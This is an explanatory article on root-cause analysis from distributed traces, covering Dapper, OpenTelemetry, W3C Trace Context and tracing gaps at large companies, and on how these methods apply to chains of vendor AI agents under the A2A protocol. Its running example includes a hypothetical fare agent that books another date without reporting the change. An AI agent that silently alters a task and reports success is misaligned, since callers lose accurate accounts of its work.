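# Root-cause analysis from distributed traces, and how far it carries over to chains of AI agents

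## Services, agent chains and what it means to find a root cause

In software operations, root-cause analysis means finding out why a running system failed. Engineers who run large web applications do much of it with distributed traces, which record the path of a single request through the application. Researchers have used traces and other monitoring data to build statistical and causal methods for identifying the component at fault. Companies now link AI agents into chains, often with agents run by other companies, and these chains fail too. How far the older methods carry over to them depends on what each method requires of the components it is applied to.

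### Microservices and how a fault spreads

A microservice is a small program that does one job in a larger application and exchanges messages with the other services over a network. An online shop might have one for the basket, another for payment and another for stock. Much of their appeal is that separate teams can write and update them without knowing much about the rest. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) lists Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and Spotify among the companies that rely on such systems, and reports that a typical system has from a dozen to hundreds of services.

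Hardly anyone knows the whole of an application that is split into services. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes this problem in Google's web search. A front-end service may send one query to many hundreds of servers, each of which searches its own piece of the index, and also to systems that check spelling, choose advertisements or look for images and news. An engineer who sees only that the results page was slow may not know which service caused the delay. Teams add and change services from week to week, so the engineer may not even know which ones took part. Each service has its own team, and nobody is an expert on all of them. Applications also share services and machines, so the delay may come from somebody else's application.

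A much smaller system from the same paper shows how a fault travels. A user's web request arrives at a front end, A, which calls two services, B and C. B can answer right away, but C has to call two more services, D and E, before it can reply to A. A then replies to the user. A hop is one handover of work together with its reply.

Suppose that E normally answers in 20 milliseconds, but a failing disk now makes it take two seconds. C is working correctly, but it cannot reply until E does, and A cannot reply until C does. The user gets a late page from A, or an error message if A times out. Three of the five services now look slow, but only E is faulty. Requests pile up inside C while it waits, so its memory use climbs, and an engineer who looks at C first will find a real anomaly there. Faults can also spread along paths that no request follows. Pham and colleagues point out that two services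 that never communicate may still affect each other because they share a virtual machine.

All this makes diagnosis by hand slow. Pham and colleagues cite earlier reports that engineers without an automated tool need at least several hours to identify a root cause, and that an hour of downtime could cost Amazon up to $100 million. The Amazon figure is an upper estimate for one very large retailer, but it explains why companies pay for the tools.

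### Telemetry, faults and failures

Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself, mainly metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number measured over time, such as E's response time or processor load. A log is a list of timestamped messages that a program writes about what happens inside it, for example that it retried a failed disk read. A trace follows one request across all the services that worked on it. It consists of spans, which are linked by a shared identifier for that request. Each span records one unit of work, with its name, start time, end time and parent span.

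In the failing-disk example, the metrics would show that E slowed down at, say, 2:05, and that C and A slowed down with it. E's log would contain the disk errors, but someone would have to think to look there. The trace of one slow request would show that C's call to E took nearly all of the two seconds the user waited.

A fault is the defect or disturbance at the origin, and a failure is the wrong or missing result that someone notices. In the web request, the fault is in the disk and the failure is the late page. Pham and colleagues use the words in much the same way. For them, a failure is a service's actual inability to do its job, and examples of faults are high processor use, heavy workload and network congestion.

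They define root-cause analysis broadly, as determining why a failure occurred, but they set the methods a narrower problem. A system has *N* services, and a monitoring system records *M* metrics from each at every time step. A failure occurs at time *t_F*, and the analysis begins somewhat later, at *t_rca*. A method receives all the metrics from some moment before the failure up to *t_rca* and has to identify the root cause. In practice, it scores the services or their metrics and picks the most likely.

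A method that returns E does well by this standard, but it leaves open whether the disk is worn out, a new release of E writes far too much to it, or a backup job on the same machine is keeping it busy. Naming the component where the fault lies is called fault localization, and it doesn't explain why the fault arose. Explaining that takes other evidence, such as E's code, its recent changes and what the people who run it remember. The explanation also has no natural end. High processor use counts as a root cause in the list above, but an investigator could still ask what made the processor busy, and what caused that in turn.

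Localization is still very useful because it directs the right team to the right place. Sigelman and colleagues report that Dapper, Google's tracing system, was sometimes enough to find the source of a slowdown, and often narrowed the search so that engineers could apply other tools locally. Applying those tools requires someone who can inspect E, and there usually is such a person when everything runs inside one company.

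### A booking that went wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step toward a goal and carries it out by calling tools or other programs, some of which are also agents. Documentation from the A2A Project, which maintains a standard for communication between agents, gives the example of an assistant that plans an international trip using separate agents for flights, hotels, local tours and currency conversion.

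Suppose an employee asks the company's agent for a flight on 4 March. The agent passes the request to an AI travel agent run by vendor 1. That agent asks vendor 2's fare agent, which calls a booking system. A ticket comes back through the same chain and every hop reports success, but the ticket is for 3 April.

Several different faults could produce this ticket. The company's agent may have written the date as 03/04, which an American reads as 4 March and most Europeans as 3 April. It may have written "4 March" and vendor 1's agent converted it incorrectly. The fare agent may have found no seat on that day and chosen another without reporting the change. The booking system may have stored the date incorrectly. The company cannot tell from the ticket alone which of these happened. It sees only what it sent to vendor 1, what came back and how long that took, as is normal for the caller in a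 vendor agent hop, and it may not know that vendor 2 exists.

An agent chain is a series of hops in which one agent passes work to the next. This one differs from the web request in how the failure is discovered. Metrics show a two-second delay within moments, but they don't show the wrong date, because every component answered promptly and without an error. The failure stays hidden until someone who knows what the employee wanted reads the ticket. Ordinary services can also return wrong answers quickly, so this is a difference of degree, but agents pass each other free text, which leaves far more room for misreading.

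A fault may also have no single clear location. Suppose the company's agent did write 03/04 and vendor 1's agent guessed which number was the month. The ticket would have been right if the company's agent had spelled out the month or if vendor 1's agent had asked. Localization then needs a convention, such as treating the earlier step as the root cause.

### What the Agent2Agent protocol lets a caller see

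The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for handing work from one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026, and on August 17, 2026 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation. A2A is meant to spare businesses from building a custom connection for each pair of agents, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support the protocol, including direct competitors, and lists production uses in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. These are the host's own claims, but they make A2A a reasonable guide to what a vendor's agent will show.

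Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the standard to four objects:

- An agent card is a public description of an agent: who provides it, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
- A message is one turn of communication between the calling agent and the remote one. It can hold text, files or structured data.
- A task is a unit of work with its own identifier and a state that changes as the work proceeds.
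- An artifact is what the task produced, such as a document or, here, a ticket.

In the travel booking, the company's agent reads the card of vendor 1's agent, finds that it can book flights and sends it a message. Vendor 1's agent opens a task, which moves from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", with the ticket attached as an artifact. While this task is open, vendor 1's agent reads the card of vendor 2's fare agent and sends it a message, and vendor 2 opens a second task with its own identifier. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives a task fields for its identifier, context, status, artifacts, message history and free-form metadata, but no dedicated field for work that the agent has passed on to someone else.

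In the specification, the state "completed" means that the task has finished successfully, but the remote agent reports this itself. The other final states are "failed", "canceled" and "rejected", and the protocol has no state to record that the caller has checked the result and accepted it. Both tasks in the booking can therefore be "completed" while the ticket is wrong. The remote agent could resolve the ambiguous date by putting the task in the state "input required", which pauses it, and asking the caller a question, but only if the agent notices the ambiguity.

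The vendor also partly controls the record of the exchange. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the remote agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and callers must not rely on finding important messages there unless the two sides have agreed on it separately. The remote agent may also answer a simple request with a single message instead of creating a task, which leaves no task states to inspect. A careful caller therefore keeps its own copy of what it sends and receives.

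These rules reflect a design principle that the specification calls "Opaque Execution". Agents cooperate using the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, and need not share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. *Core Concepts and Components in A2A*, part of the protocol's documentation, describes the remote agent as a black box whose inner workings, memory and tools are hidden from the caller. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) argue for this design on the grounds that the remote agent may reason over private context or call several internal tools, while the caller needs only a stable contract for assigning the work and following the result. They contrast A2A with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to tools whose inputs and outputs are described.

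Vendors have good reason to accept such terms, since they can sell an agent's work without revealing how the agent works. A vendor that wants to disclose more can put it in the metadata or declare an extension to the protocol, but the basic contract does not require this. A company that suspects vendor 1's agent therefore cannot carry out the second half of Google's procedure, in which engineers examine the suspect component with other tools.

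### What the methods need

Methods for locating faults in microservices grew up around components like D and E, which one company owns, can modify and calls all the time. Each method needs certain things from the components it diagnoses, though few need everything, and a vendor agent hop may not supply them. Four needs come up again and again:

1. Instrumentation, meaning code in the component that creates spans and passes on the identifiers by which they can later be joined.
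2. Many comparable requests, so that an analyst can set the failed ones against similar ones that succeeded.
3. A stable baseline, which is telemetry from normal operation that still describes how the component behaves when nothing is wrong.
4. The ability to run again: to repeat a request, with or without one thing changed, and see whether the failure returns.

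## How a distributed trace is recorded

Instrumentation comes before the other three needs, because without spans there are no traces to compare. Google's Dapper is a well-documented early example of tracing in daily use across a large company. Sigelman and colleagues built it to cover nearly every program, because traces lose much of their value when even small parts of the system are missing, and to run all the time, because odd behaviour is often difficult to reproduce. It therefore could not noticeably slow a service, since the service's team would turn it off. It also could not depend on each developer adding tracing code by hand, since some would forget it or get it wrong.

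### The request from A to E

Each call in the web request described earlier, from A to B and C and from C to D and E, is a remote procedure call (RPC), in which one program asks another to run a function and send back the result. Dapper records the request as follows:

1. The request reaches A without any identifiers. Dapper's library in A creates a root span, which is a span with no parent, and gives the new trace a random 64-bit identifier. The library also decides whether to record this request at all.
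2. The library attaches a trace context to the thread that is handling the request. A thread is one line of execution inside a program, and a server runs many of them at once for different requests. The trace context is a small container for the trace identifier and the identifier of the current span.
3. When A calls B and C, the RPC library reads the context from the thread. It creates one span per call, with the root span as parent, and sends the identifiers along with the call.
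4. The same library in C takes the identifiers out of the incoming call and attaches them to C's thread. C's calls to D and E then get the right parent, although C's programmers wrote no code for this.
5. C may put off some of its work by storing it as a callback, a piece of code that another thread runs later. The library stores the trace context with the callback and restores it when the callback runs.
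6. Each program writes its spans to a log file on its own machine. A background program collects them and sends them to a central store, which keeps all the spans of a trace in one row.

The table below shows the trace when E's disk is failing. The times are invented, and short numbers replace the 64-bit span identifiers.

| Span | Parent | Work | Start (ms) | End (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A handles the user's request | 0 | 2,036 |
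| 2 | 1 | A calls B | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | A calls C | 2 | 2,030 |
| 4 | 3 | C calls D | 6 | 21 |
| 5 | 3 | C calls E | 6 | 2,024 |

Span 3 lasted 2,028 milliseconds, but C spent 2,018 of those waiting for E, so C itself added only about 10 milliseconds. An engineer can follow the delay from span 1 to span 3 to span 5 and stop there. Without the parent column, the table would still show two slow calls, but not that one was slow because of the other.

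Sigelman and colleagues give two reasons for sending spans to the store separately from the replies. Some traces at Google contain thousands of spans, while the replies are often smaller than ten kilobytes, so including the trace in the replies would swamp the network traffic that engineers want to measure. Some services also reply before the services they called have finished, so a trace sent with the reply would miss the remaining work. Half of the data reached the store within 15 seconds, although about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% could take many hours. Because the replies don't include the spans, a caller needs access to the store to see a service's internal spans.

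### Clocks that disagree

Dapper records timestamps from both ends of a call, so span 5 also includes when E received the request and when it sent its reply. These times come from E's clock, which may not match C's. Suppose E's clock read 509 when the request arrived and 2,520 when the reply left. If the two clocks are assumed to match, E sent the reply about half a second after C received it.

Dapper's analysis tools correct for this by using the order of events. A caller always sends a request before the other side receives it, and the other side always sends its reply before the caller receives it. Let *d* be the number of milliseconds by which E's clock is ahead of C's. Then:

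- 509 − *d* is at least 6, because C sent the request at 6, so *d* is at most 503.
- 2,520 − *d* is at most 2,024, because C had the reply by then, so *d* is at least 496.

On C's clock, the request therefore reached E between 6 and 13, and the reply left E between 2,017 and 2,024. E worked for 2,520 − 509 = 2,011 milliseconds. Both readings come from E's clock, so the offset does not affect this figure. The network took the other 7 milliseconds, so it did not cause the delay. The range for *d* is always as wide as the total network time, so the correction is most precise when the network is fast.

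### Recording one request in a thousand

Creating a span takes about 200 nanoseconds, but writing it to disk takes longer. Sigelman and colleagues measured how tracing affected latency on a web search cluster. Average latency rose by 16.3% when Dapper recorded every request, by 9.4% when it recorded every second one and by 2.12% when it recorded one in 16. At one in 1,024, the measured change was −0.20%. The experimental error was 2.5%, so the last two results are indistinguishable from no effect.

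The first production version recorded an average of one request in 1,024. Sigelman and colleagues argue that this is enough for a busy service because any pattern worth noticing will occur thousands of times. The chance of recording at least one affected request is above 99% when a problem affects 5,000 requests, which supports their argument. The chance falls to about 62% for 1,000 affected requests and about 0.1% for a single one.

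The case for sampling depends on traffic. Ertl (2021), in *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces*, calls sampling "often a necessary evil" and notes that a higher rate raises the chance that the data will explain a failure. A service with a few dozen requests per second can record them all, and Google was moving to an adaptive scheme that aimed for a fixed number of traces per unit of time and so sampled low-traffic services at a higher rate. A company whose agents book a few hundred flights a day could also keep every trace, and would need to, because an error such as a wrong ticket may occur only once.

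Dapper also had to limit how much sampled data it stored, which in 2010 was already more than a terabyte per day. For each span, the collection system converts the trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the span only if that number is below a threshold. All spans in a trace share the identifier, so the system keeps or drops the whole trace, even when thousands of machines contributed to it.

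Some later tools wait until a request has finished and keep its trace if the request was slow or returned an error. This works well for the failing disk but would miss the wrong ticket, since every hop reported success. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes keeping selected spans of a trace instead of keeping or dropping the whole trace. The method matches the trace to a graph of the paths that the program's code allows, keeps some of the segments, and later uses the graph to rebuild the trace's structure.

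### Method names without content

Dapper records the name of the method a program called but not the data in the call. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledge that the data might help explain some slowdowns, but they leave it out because it may contain information that other employees, including engineers who work on performance, should not see. Developers who want more detail can add annotations to a span, in the form of timestamped notes or named values. Applications had added at least one annotation to 70% of spans and 90% of traces.

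In the travel booking, a Dapper-style trace of the company's own systems would show that a call to a booking method succeeded and how long it took, but not whether the agent wrote the date as "4 March" or "03/04". Finding the cause of a wrong answer usually requires the content of the messages, which is also the data there is most reason to keep secret.

Trace identifiers make it possible to store the content of requests separately from the traces. Engineers who worked on Google's search took common queries from a secure log outside Dapper and used the trace identifiers to match them to traces. They could then list example queries that were slow in each part of the search system, although Dapper itself held no queries. A company can do the same with messages to an agent by storing them under tighter access rules and looking them up by trace identifier when something goes wrong.

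### What Google's engineers got from it

About 200 Google engineers used Dapper's web interface on a typical weekday, and between 750 and 1,000 used it over a week. Engineers evidently found the tool worth opening, but these figures don't measure how often it led them to a cause. The two cases that Sigelman and colleagues describe in most detail are more informative.

The Ads Review team, whose software checks new advertisements against Google's policies, used Dapper while rewriting one of its services from scratch. Traces revealed requests that ran one after another unnecessarily, often inside systems that the team had not written. They also revealed queries that went to the main copy of a database when a read-only copy would have worked and used fewer resources. The team estimates that it cut latency roughly a hundredfold using data from Dapper. Tracing probably does not deserve all the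 credit, because a rewrite gives many chances to make a service faster.

The other case is the web search described earlier, which Google calls universal search. Dozens of teams contribute to it, and Sigelman and colleagues report that even Google's best engineers "routinely guess wrong" about why it is slow. An engineer wrote a small program that extracts the critical path from each trace, the chain of calls that determined the total time. In the table above, that chain is spans 1, 3 and 5. Most of the unusually slow searches had a brief network problem on the critical path. The traces also revealed resource-intensive queries caused by unintended interactions between services. These were often easy to fix, but engineers had struggled to find them before.

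Both cases are mainly about speed. Sigelman and colleagues say that Dapper has helped find faults but has generally been more useful for solving performance problems and understanding how large systems behave. In an emergency, engineers could often use it to locate a bottleneck, because they could read fresh traces directly from the machines within seconds. It helped less when a shared storage system suddenly came under load, because diagnosis then required totals across many traces, which Dapper could not produce quickly enough.

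### Delays that a trace does not explain

A trace describes one request, so it can miss causes that lie in other requests. For example, a request may be slow because others were ahead of it in a queue. Its trace will show a long span at the right service but will not identify the requests that caused the wait. Sigelman and colleagues suggest having programs record their queue lengths as annotations, and sampling overlapping requests in pairs to compare their delays.

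Batching causes a different error. A storage service may collect several small writes and carry them out together for efficiency. Dapper allows only one trace identifier per span, so it attributes the whole batch to one request and none of it to the others.

Dapper's traces also lack information from the operating system. Google had tools that recorded operating-system events, but linking their output to a particular trace was difficult. Sigelman and colleagues say that, for these reasons, Dapper is effective at finding the slow part of a system but not always enough to find the root cause.

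### One company and one set of libraries

Dapper depended on how uniform Google's software was. Nearly all of Google's programs used the same RPC framework, threading model and library for deferred work. The Dapper team added its instrumentation to this shared code, in fewer than 1,000 lines of C++ and fewer than 800 lines of Java, and it reached thousands of applications without changes to their own code. Older programs that used the common libraries only had to be recompiled with the new versions. Developers had to pass on the trace context by hand in only 40 C++ and 33 Java applications.

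Common ownership also mattered. Google included the collecting program in the standard installation on virtually every server. Teams rarely turned tracing off, and when one did, the Dapper team could notice it in an audit and measure the actual overhead. The overhead was negligible each time, and tracing was turned back on.

*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) notes that collecting traces usually still requires modifying the services' source code to create the spans and assign the correct trace identifier, and describes this as complex and demanding. A company can require its own teams to do that work but can only ask a vendor to do it.

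### From Pinpoint to a shared header

Before Dapper, Pinpoint (2002), an early version of Magpie (2003) and X-Trace (2007) had already attached a global identifier to each request so that records from different machines could be joined. All three placed most of their instrumentation in shared software. Magpie later dropped the identifier because it was difficult to pass on correctly, and relied instead on a hand-written description of how events relate in each application. X-Trace also recorded every handover between software layers inside a machine, which Google considered too much overhead for its purposes. Other research tools used no identifiers and inferred the paths of requests statistically from the messages. Dapper provided evidence that a sparse version of the identifier-based approach, with sampling and a few instrumented libraries, works at very large scale.

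Open-source tools such as Zipkin and Jaeger brought span-based tracing to other companies. OpenTelemetry, the open-source project that many companies now build on, is a set of components that includes an interface for creating spans in many programming languages, ready-made instrumentation for common frameworks, and exporters that send finished spans to a separate storage or analysis tool of the company's choice. The project also publishes naming conventions for what spans should contain, including some for calls to AI models.

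Inside a program, OpenTelemetry works much as Dapper does. In Java, for example, it keeps the context with the thread and wraps the code that hands work to other threads. When one service calls another, OpenTelemetry writes the context into the outgoing call and reads it on the receiving side. The receiving service usually creates its own child span, whereas Dapper puts both ends of the call in one span. The request from A to E would therefore typically produce nine spans, one for A's handling of the user's request and two for each of the four calls.

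The two sides of a call must agree on how to write the context down. For years each tracing product had its own format, and a trace broke wherever a request passed from one product to another. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, addressed this with a common header for web requests. W3C's *Trace Context publication history* lists a first public draft in November 2018 and a finished standard in February 2020. The current text is W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), which differs from the 2020 version only in editorial changes. Its main header, `traceparent`, looks like this:

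`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

It has four fields, all in hexadecimal characters:

| Field | Characters | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | 2 | 00 | Version of the header format |
| trace-id | 32 | 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | Identifier of the whole trace |
| parent-id | 16 | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | The caller's identifier for this request, usually its span |
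| trace-flags | 2 | 01 | Options, of which version 00 defines only "sampled" |

When C calls E, it puts the identifier of its span for the call in the parent-id field. E keeps the trace-id and uses the parent-id as the parent of its new span. If E then calls another service, it sends the same trace-id with a new parent-id. The "sampled" flag indicates that C may have recorded the request, so that E can record the same requests as C and the trace has no gap at E. The standard treats the flag as only a recommendation, because the caller may have a bug, E may be under much heavier load, or an attacker may set the flag on every request to overload the tracing system.

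A second header, `tracestate`, lets each tracing product add its own entry. If a request passes from one product to another and back, the first product can find its earlier position there. The standard forbids personal information in either header. It also allows a service to discard the incoming identifiers and start a new trace, for instance when a request arrives from another company.

The header standardizes only the identifiers, not what a service must record about a request or who may read the record, so two companies can both follow the standard and still each see only their own part of a trace.

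W3C has been working on a second version, partly because of sampling. Different tools can make the same sampling decision about a trace if they all derive it from the trace identifier, as Dapper's collectors do. OpenTelemetry found that hashing the identifier was unsuitable for a specification that has to work the same way in every programming language, and asked W3C how much of the identifier was truly random. The draft adds a flag that guarantees that 56 bits of the identifier are random. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) says the new version should also let a reply carry trace context back to the caller, a feature meant mainly for web browsers. The charter gave the last quarter of 2025 as the expected completion date.

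### How complete traces are inside one company

Sigelman and colleagues estimated that nearly every production process at Google supported tracing. They could not count exactly because Dapper cannot detect a process that produces no traces. More recent studies of other companies have found substantial gaps in tracing coverage.

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) examines 6.5 million traces that Meta's tracing system, Canopy, recorded on one day in December 2022, when Meta had about 18,500 active services. Many paths through the traces ended early because a service had reached its limit on trace data, records had been lost, or a service had no instrumentation. The caller's record still shows that it sent a request, and Canopy adds a placeholder for the missing service. Some placeholders could be identified as databases, which usually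 make no further calls, so little was lost. Most could not be identified this way, and the rest of the path after them cannot be recovered.

The losses were heaviest deep inside the traces. For a service that ranks items such as posts in a user's feed, 80% of the call paths that reached the third level ended in a placeholder. However, this service's traces were on average only 2.3 levels deep, and most never reached the third level. Huye and colleagues chose three important functions because their services were likely to pass on the context correctly, so less important services at Meta may well do worse.

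Traces can also contradict themselves. Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, published large sets of traces in 2021 and 2022 that are widely used in research, and DOCC Lab, a research group at Tufts University, reports that many of them are inconsistent. If an analyst discards every inconsistent trace, only 58.32% of the 2021 set and 86.42% of the 2022 set can be rebuilt accurately. The group's algorithm, Casper, uses redundant information in the data to raise these shares to 83.82% and 98.6%. These figures describe the published data, and Alibaba's internal records may be better.

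The most detailed evidence on why traces break comes from TikTok's parent company. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one break in 673 of 1,133 services (59.4%) in July 2025. Typically, a service puts a task in a custom queue, and the task contains the business data but not the trace context. A worker later picks up the task, does the job and calls the next service, and this call appears as the start of a new trace. The user notices nothing, and ordinary tests pass because the result is correct.

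The 59.4% may be too high because the count relies largely on calls that appear to start a trace, and many of them legitimately do, such as scheduled maintenance tasks. Of 1,088 such calls the team inspected, only 15.6% had lost their context, while 53.3% did not come from a user request or were separate on purpose. That sample covered just 73 services, so it doesn't give a corrected figure for the whole fleet.

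Copying the context everywhere would not fix the problem. A task that retries a failed request should stay linked to that request but should not inherit a deadline that has already passed. A batch that serves several requests has no single parent, a difficulty that the Dapper paper described in 2010. Someone therefore has to work out what each handover means, and engineers at the company needed a median of 90 minutes per break, not counting review and release.

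Backstitch gives this work to an AI coding agent. The agent replays traffic to see whether a suspicious call really depends on user requests, searches the code for the handover that lost the context, proposes a change and replays the same traffic to check it. Between April and August 2026, the share of monitored call types with a break that needed repair fell from 20.12% to 8.55%. Weighted by traffic, it fell from 6.90% to 1.87%, so most of the remaining breaks are on little-used paths. Dang and colleagues also followed 240 repaired calls, whose break rate fell from 90.46% to 4.69%. They included only breaks that were later gone from production records, so a large drop was expected, but the result does show that the improvement came right after the repairs were released.

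All of this relied on access to source code, often another team's. On a test set of 78 breaks that engineers had already fixed, Backstitch changed the right place in every case. When the researchers withheld the source code of the services' shared libraries, it found 55 of the 78.

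## What a trace shows when a hop is a vendor's agent

To repair a broken trace, engineers need the source code of the service that broke it, and a company does not have the source code of a vendor's agent. In the travel booking, the company's trace therefore has a single span, recorded by the company's own agent, for everything that happened after the company called vendor 1.

### The caller's span for the booking

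OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers this kind of call. The table lists the main fields, with invented values. The company has chosen to record the messages.

| Field | When the caller records it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| start and end | always | 10:02:10 to 10:02:31 |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | always | `invoke_agent` |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | always | vendor 1 |
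| `server.address` | recommended for a remote agent | agents.vendor1.example |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | when available | Travel Agent |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | when available | 2.3.0 |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | recommended | empty, because vendor 1 does not report it |
| `error.type` | only if the operation ended in an error | empty |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | only if the company opts in | "Book a flight on 4 March" |
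| `gen_ai.output.messages` | only if the company opts in | "Booked. Your flight leaves on 3 April" |

The dates in the last two rows differ, but the span counts as a success because the call to vendor 1 ended normally. The `error.type` field is for problems such as a timeout or a server's 500 error, so a dashboard that counts errors would not include this booking.

Vendor 1 itself declares the agent's name and version. It can change the model or the instructions behind version 2.3.0 without changing the number, so an unchanged version is weak evidence that the agent still behaves as it did last week. The model's name would help, but only vendor 1 can supply it.

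The company can add its own evaluation result to the trace. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a register of field names, includes separate fields for an evaluation's name, score, label (such as "correct" or "incorrect") and explanation. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that OpenTelemetry provides fields for these results but does not perform the evaluation. The company would have to write a check that compares the date on the ticket with the date the employee asked for. That check would detect the mistake within seconds but would not show who made it.

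The messages help narrow down where the date went wrong. If the company's agent wrote "4 March", as in the table, the error occurred beyond the boundary, at vendor 1, vendor 2 or the booking system. If it wrote "03/04", the company is partly at fault for sending an ambiguous date.

### Recording the messages

Message content is off by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers calls to a model, makes prompts and replies opt-in and warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, from a company that offers a database for telemetry, describes three settings:

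- Record no messages, which is the default.
- Put the messages on the span. This is convenient, but spans have size limits, and everyone who can read the traces can read the messages.
- Put the messages in a separate store with its own access rules, and keep only a reference on the span. The conventions recommend this for production systems with a lot of telemetry or sensitive data.

A separate store is similar to the secure query log that Google's search engineers matched to their traces. Instrumentation may also filter or shorten messages, so a company that wants evidence about dates has to make sure the recorded messages still contain them.

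A company can also record requests outside the agent, at a gateway that all its outgoing requests pass through. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* proposes the spans such a gateway should produce in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. In one example, an agent tries to delete a customer's data, the gateway refuses, and the trace records which rule caused the refusal. A similar rule could reject any booking request that writes a date only in digits, which would remove one of the possible faults in the travel booking before the request left the company.

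### The spans a vendor could record

According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry formed its generative AI group in April 2024, and the group's conventions at first covered only model calls. They now also cover agents, tools, document retrieval, predefined workflows and MCP. A `chat` span records one model call, an `execute_tool` span one use of a tool, and an `invoke_agent` span one piece of work by an agent. When an agent is remote, the caller records one `invoke_agent` span, and the agent's own system can record another, with the details beneath it.

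If both vendors recorded everything and sent it to one place, the booking might look like this:

```
invoke_agent travel-agent            company calls vendor 1: "4 March"
└─ invoke_agent travel-agent         vendor 1 does the work
   ├─ chat                           model reads the request
   ├─ invoke_agent fare-agent        vendor 1 calls vendor 2: "3 April"
   │  └─ invoke_agent fare-agent     vendor 2 does the work
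   │     └─ execute_tool book_fare   date: 3 April
   └─ chat                           model writes the reply
```

The date goes into vendor 1's agent as 4 March and comes out as 3 April before vendor 2 has done anything. An engineer could locate the fault in a minute. If the vendors left out the message content, which is the default, the tree would still show every step and its duration, but not where the date changed.

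Even the full tree would not explain the error. Wang notes that agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning and appear only if the agent's framework or other instrumentation creates them.

### Are the conventions stable?

Shah (2026) reported on June 22, in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, that OpenTelemetry had released a stable version of the conventions that month. But Wang writes that they were still in development and had no official release as of August 21.

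OpenTelemetry's own pages support Wang. *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* was labeled "Development" and said an updated transition plan would come before the conventions became stable. OpenTelemetry then replaced that page with a notice, *Moved*, which sends readers to a separate repository for generative AI. The register of field names marks each current field as moved and none as stable. Shah cites no release number, and his sample code uses `gen_ai.system` and `gen_ai.prompt`, which OpenTelemetry lists as deprecated. He may have mistaken the move to a new repository, which Wang also dates to June, for a stable release.

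The status matters when two companies try to combine their spans. OpenTelemetry tells existing instrumentation not to change its default version of the conventions, so old and new field names will coexist for some time. The Kubernetes proposal's examples still use the old name `gen_ai.system`. Some tools follow other conventions, such as OpenInference, which predates OpenTelemetry's. Software can translate between conventions, but someone has to write and maintain it.

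### When the vendor starts a new trace

Suppose the company's agent sends a `traceparent` header and vendor 1's system discards it, as the W3C standard allows. Vendor 1's spans then carry a trace identifier the company has never seen. Even if someone put all the spans in one database, the trace identifiers would not connect vendor 1's spans to the company's.

Under A2A, both sides also know the task's identifier, which can partly make up for this. If vendor 1 records that identifier on its spans, its engineers can search for it when the company complains. Otherwise they have to search by customer and time, which may be enough for an agent that handles ten bookings an hour but not for one that handles thousands. OpenTelemetry also lets a span link to a span in another trace, so vendor 1 could start its own trace, make its own sampling decision and still store the company's trace and span identifiers.

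The company can still check only its own span. A useful contract would require vendor 1 to store the task identifier with every trace and to keep the traces for as long as a mistake in that kind of work might take to surface. For example, an employee who doesn't read the ticket closely may not notice the wrong date until the day of travel, weeks after the booking.

### When the vendor keeps the identifier and the spans

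Vendor 1 may instead accept the company's trace identifier but send its spans only to its own store. If vendor 1 passes the identifier on, vendor 2's spans carry it too. The spans could then be joined into one trace, but they are in three stores, and each company can read only its own. AI Engineer, in an account of a talk at its 2025 conference, notes that a tracing platform can rebuild the whole operation when both sides export their spans to the same place, and that with an MCP server there is the further question of who controls it.

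The company sees one 21-second span with nothing beneath it, just as it would if vendor 1 had discarded the header. To find out whether vendor 1 did discard it, the company has to ask vendor 1 to look up the trace identifier.

The identifier lets the company complain about one exact request, and vendor 1's engineers can go straight to that request's spans. The company still has to trust their answer, and if vendor 1 samples its traces, it may not have recorded the request.

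A contract can require vendor 1 to record every request from this customer and to answer questions about a trace within a set time. A shared store that both companies can read would change more. Vendor 1 could copy the spans for this customer's requests to it, leaving out whatever it does not want to share.

### When the vendor returns selected spans

If vendor 1 provides some of its spans with their original identifiers, the company's tracing tool can place them under the company's own span, and the trace then shows steps inside the vendor's agent. But vendor 1 chose which steps to include, and it has a stake in the result because who pays for a new ticket may depend on where the fault occurred.

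The company can test this account at its edges:

- The request in vendor 1's spans should match the one the company sent, and the reply should match the one it received. The Kubernetes proposal suggests referring to prompts by a hash, a short value computed from the text, to avoid logging them in full. The two companies could compare hashes in the same way, provided that both compute them from exactly the same text.
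- The times should fit. Suppose vendor 1 reports a model call of 3 seconds, a call to the fare agent of 11 seconds and another model call of 2 seconds, one after the other. That accounts for 16 of the company's 21 seconds. The other 5 may be network time or a queue, but they may also hide a step that vendor 1 left out.
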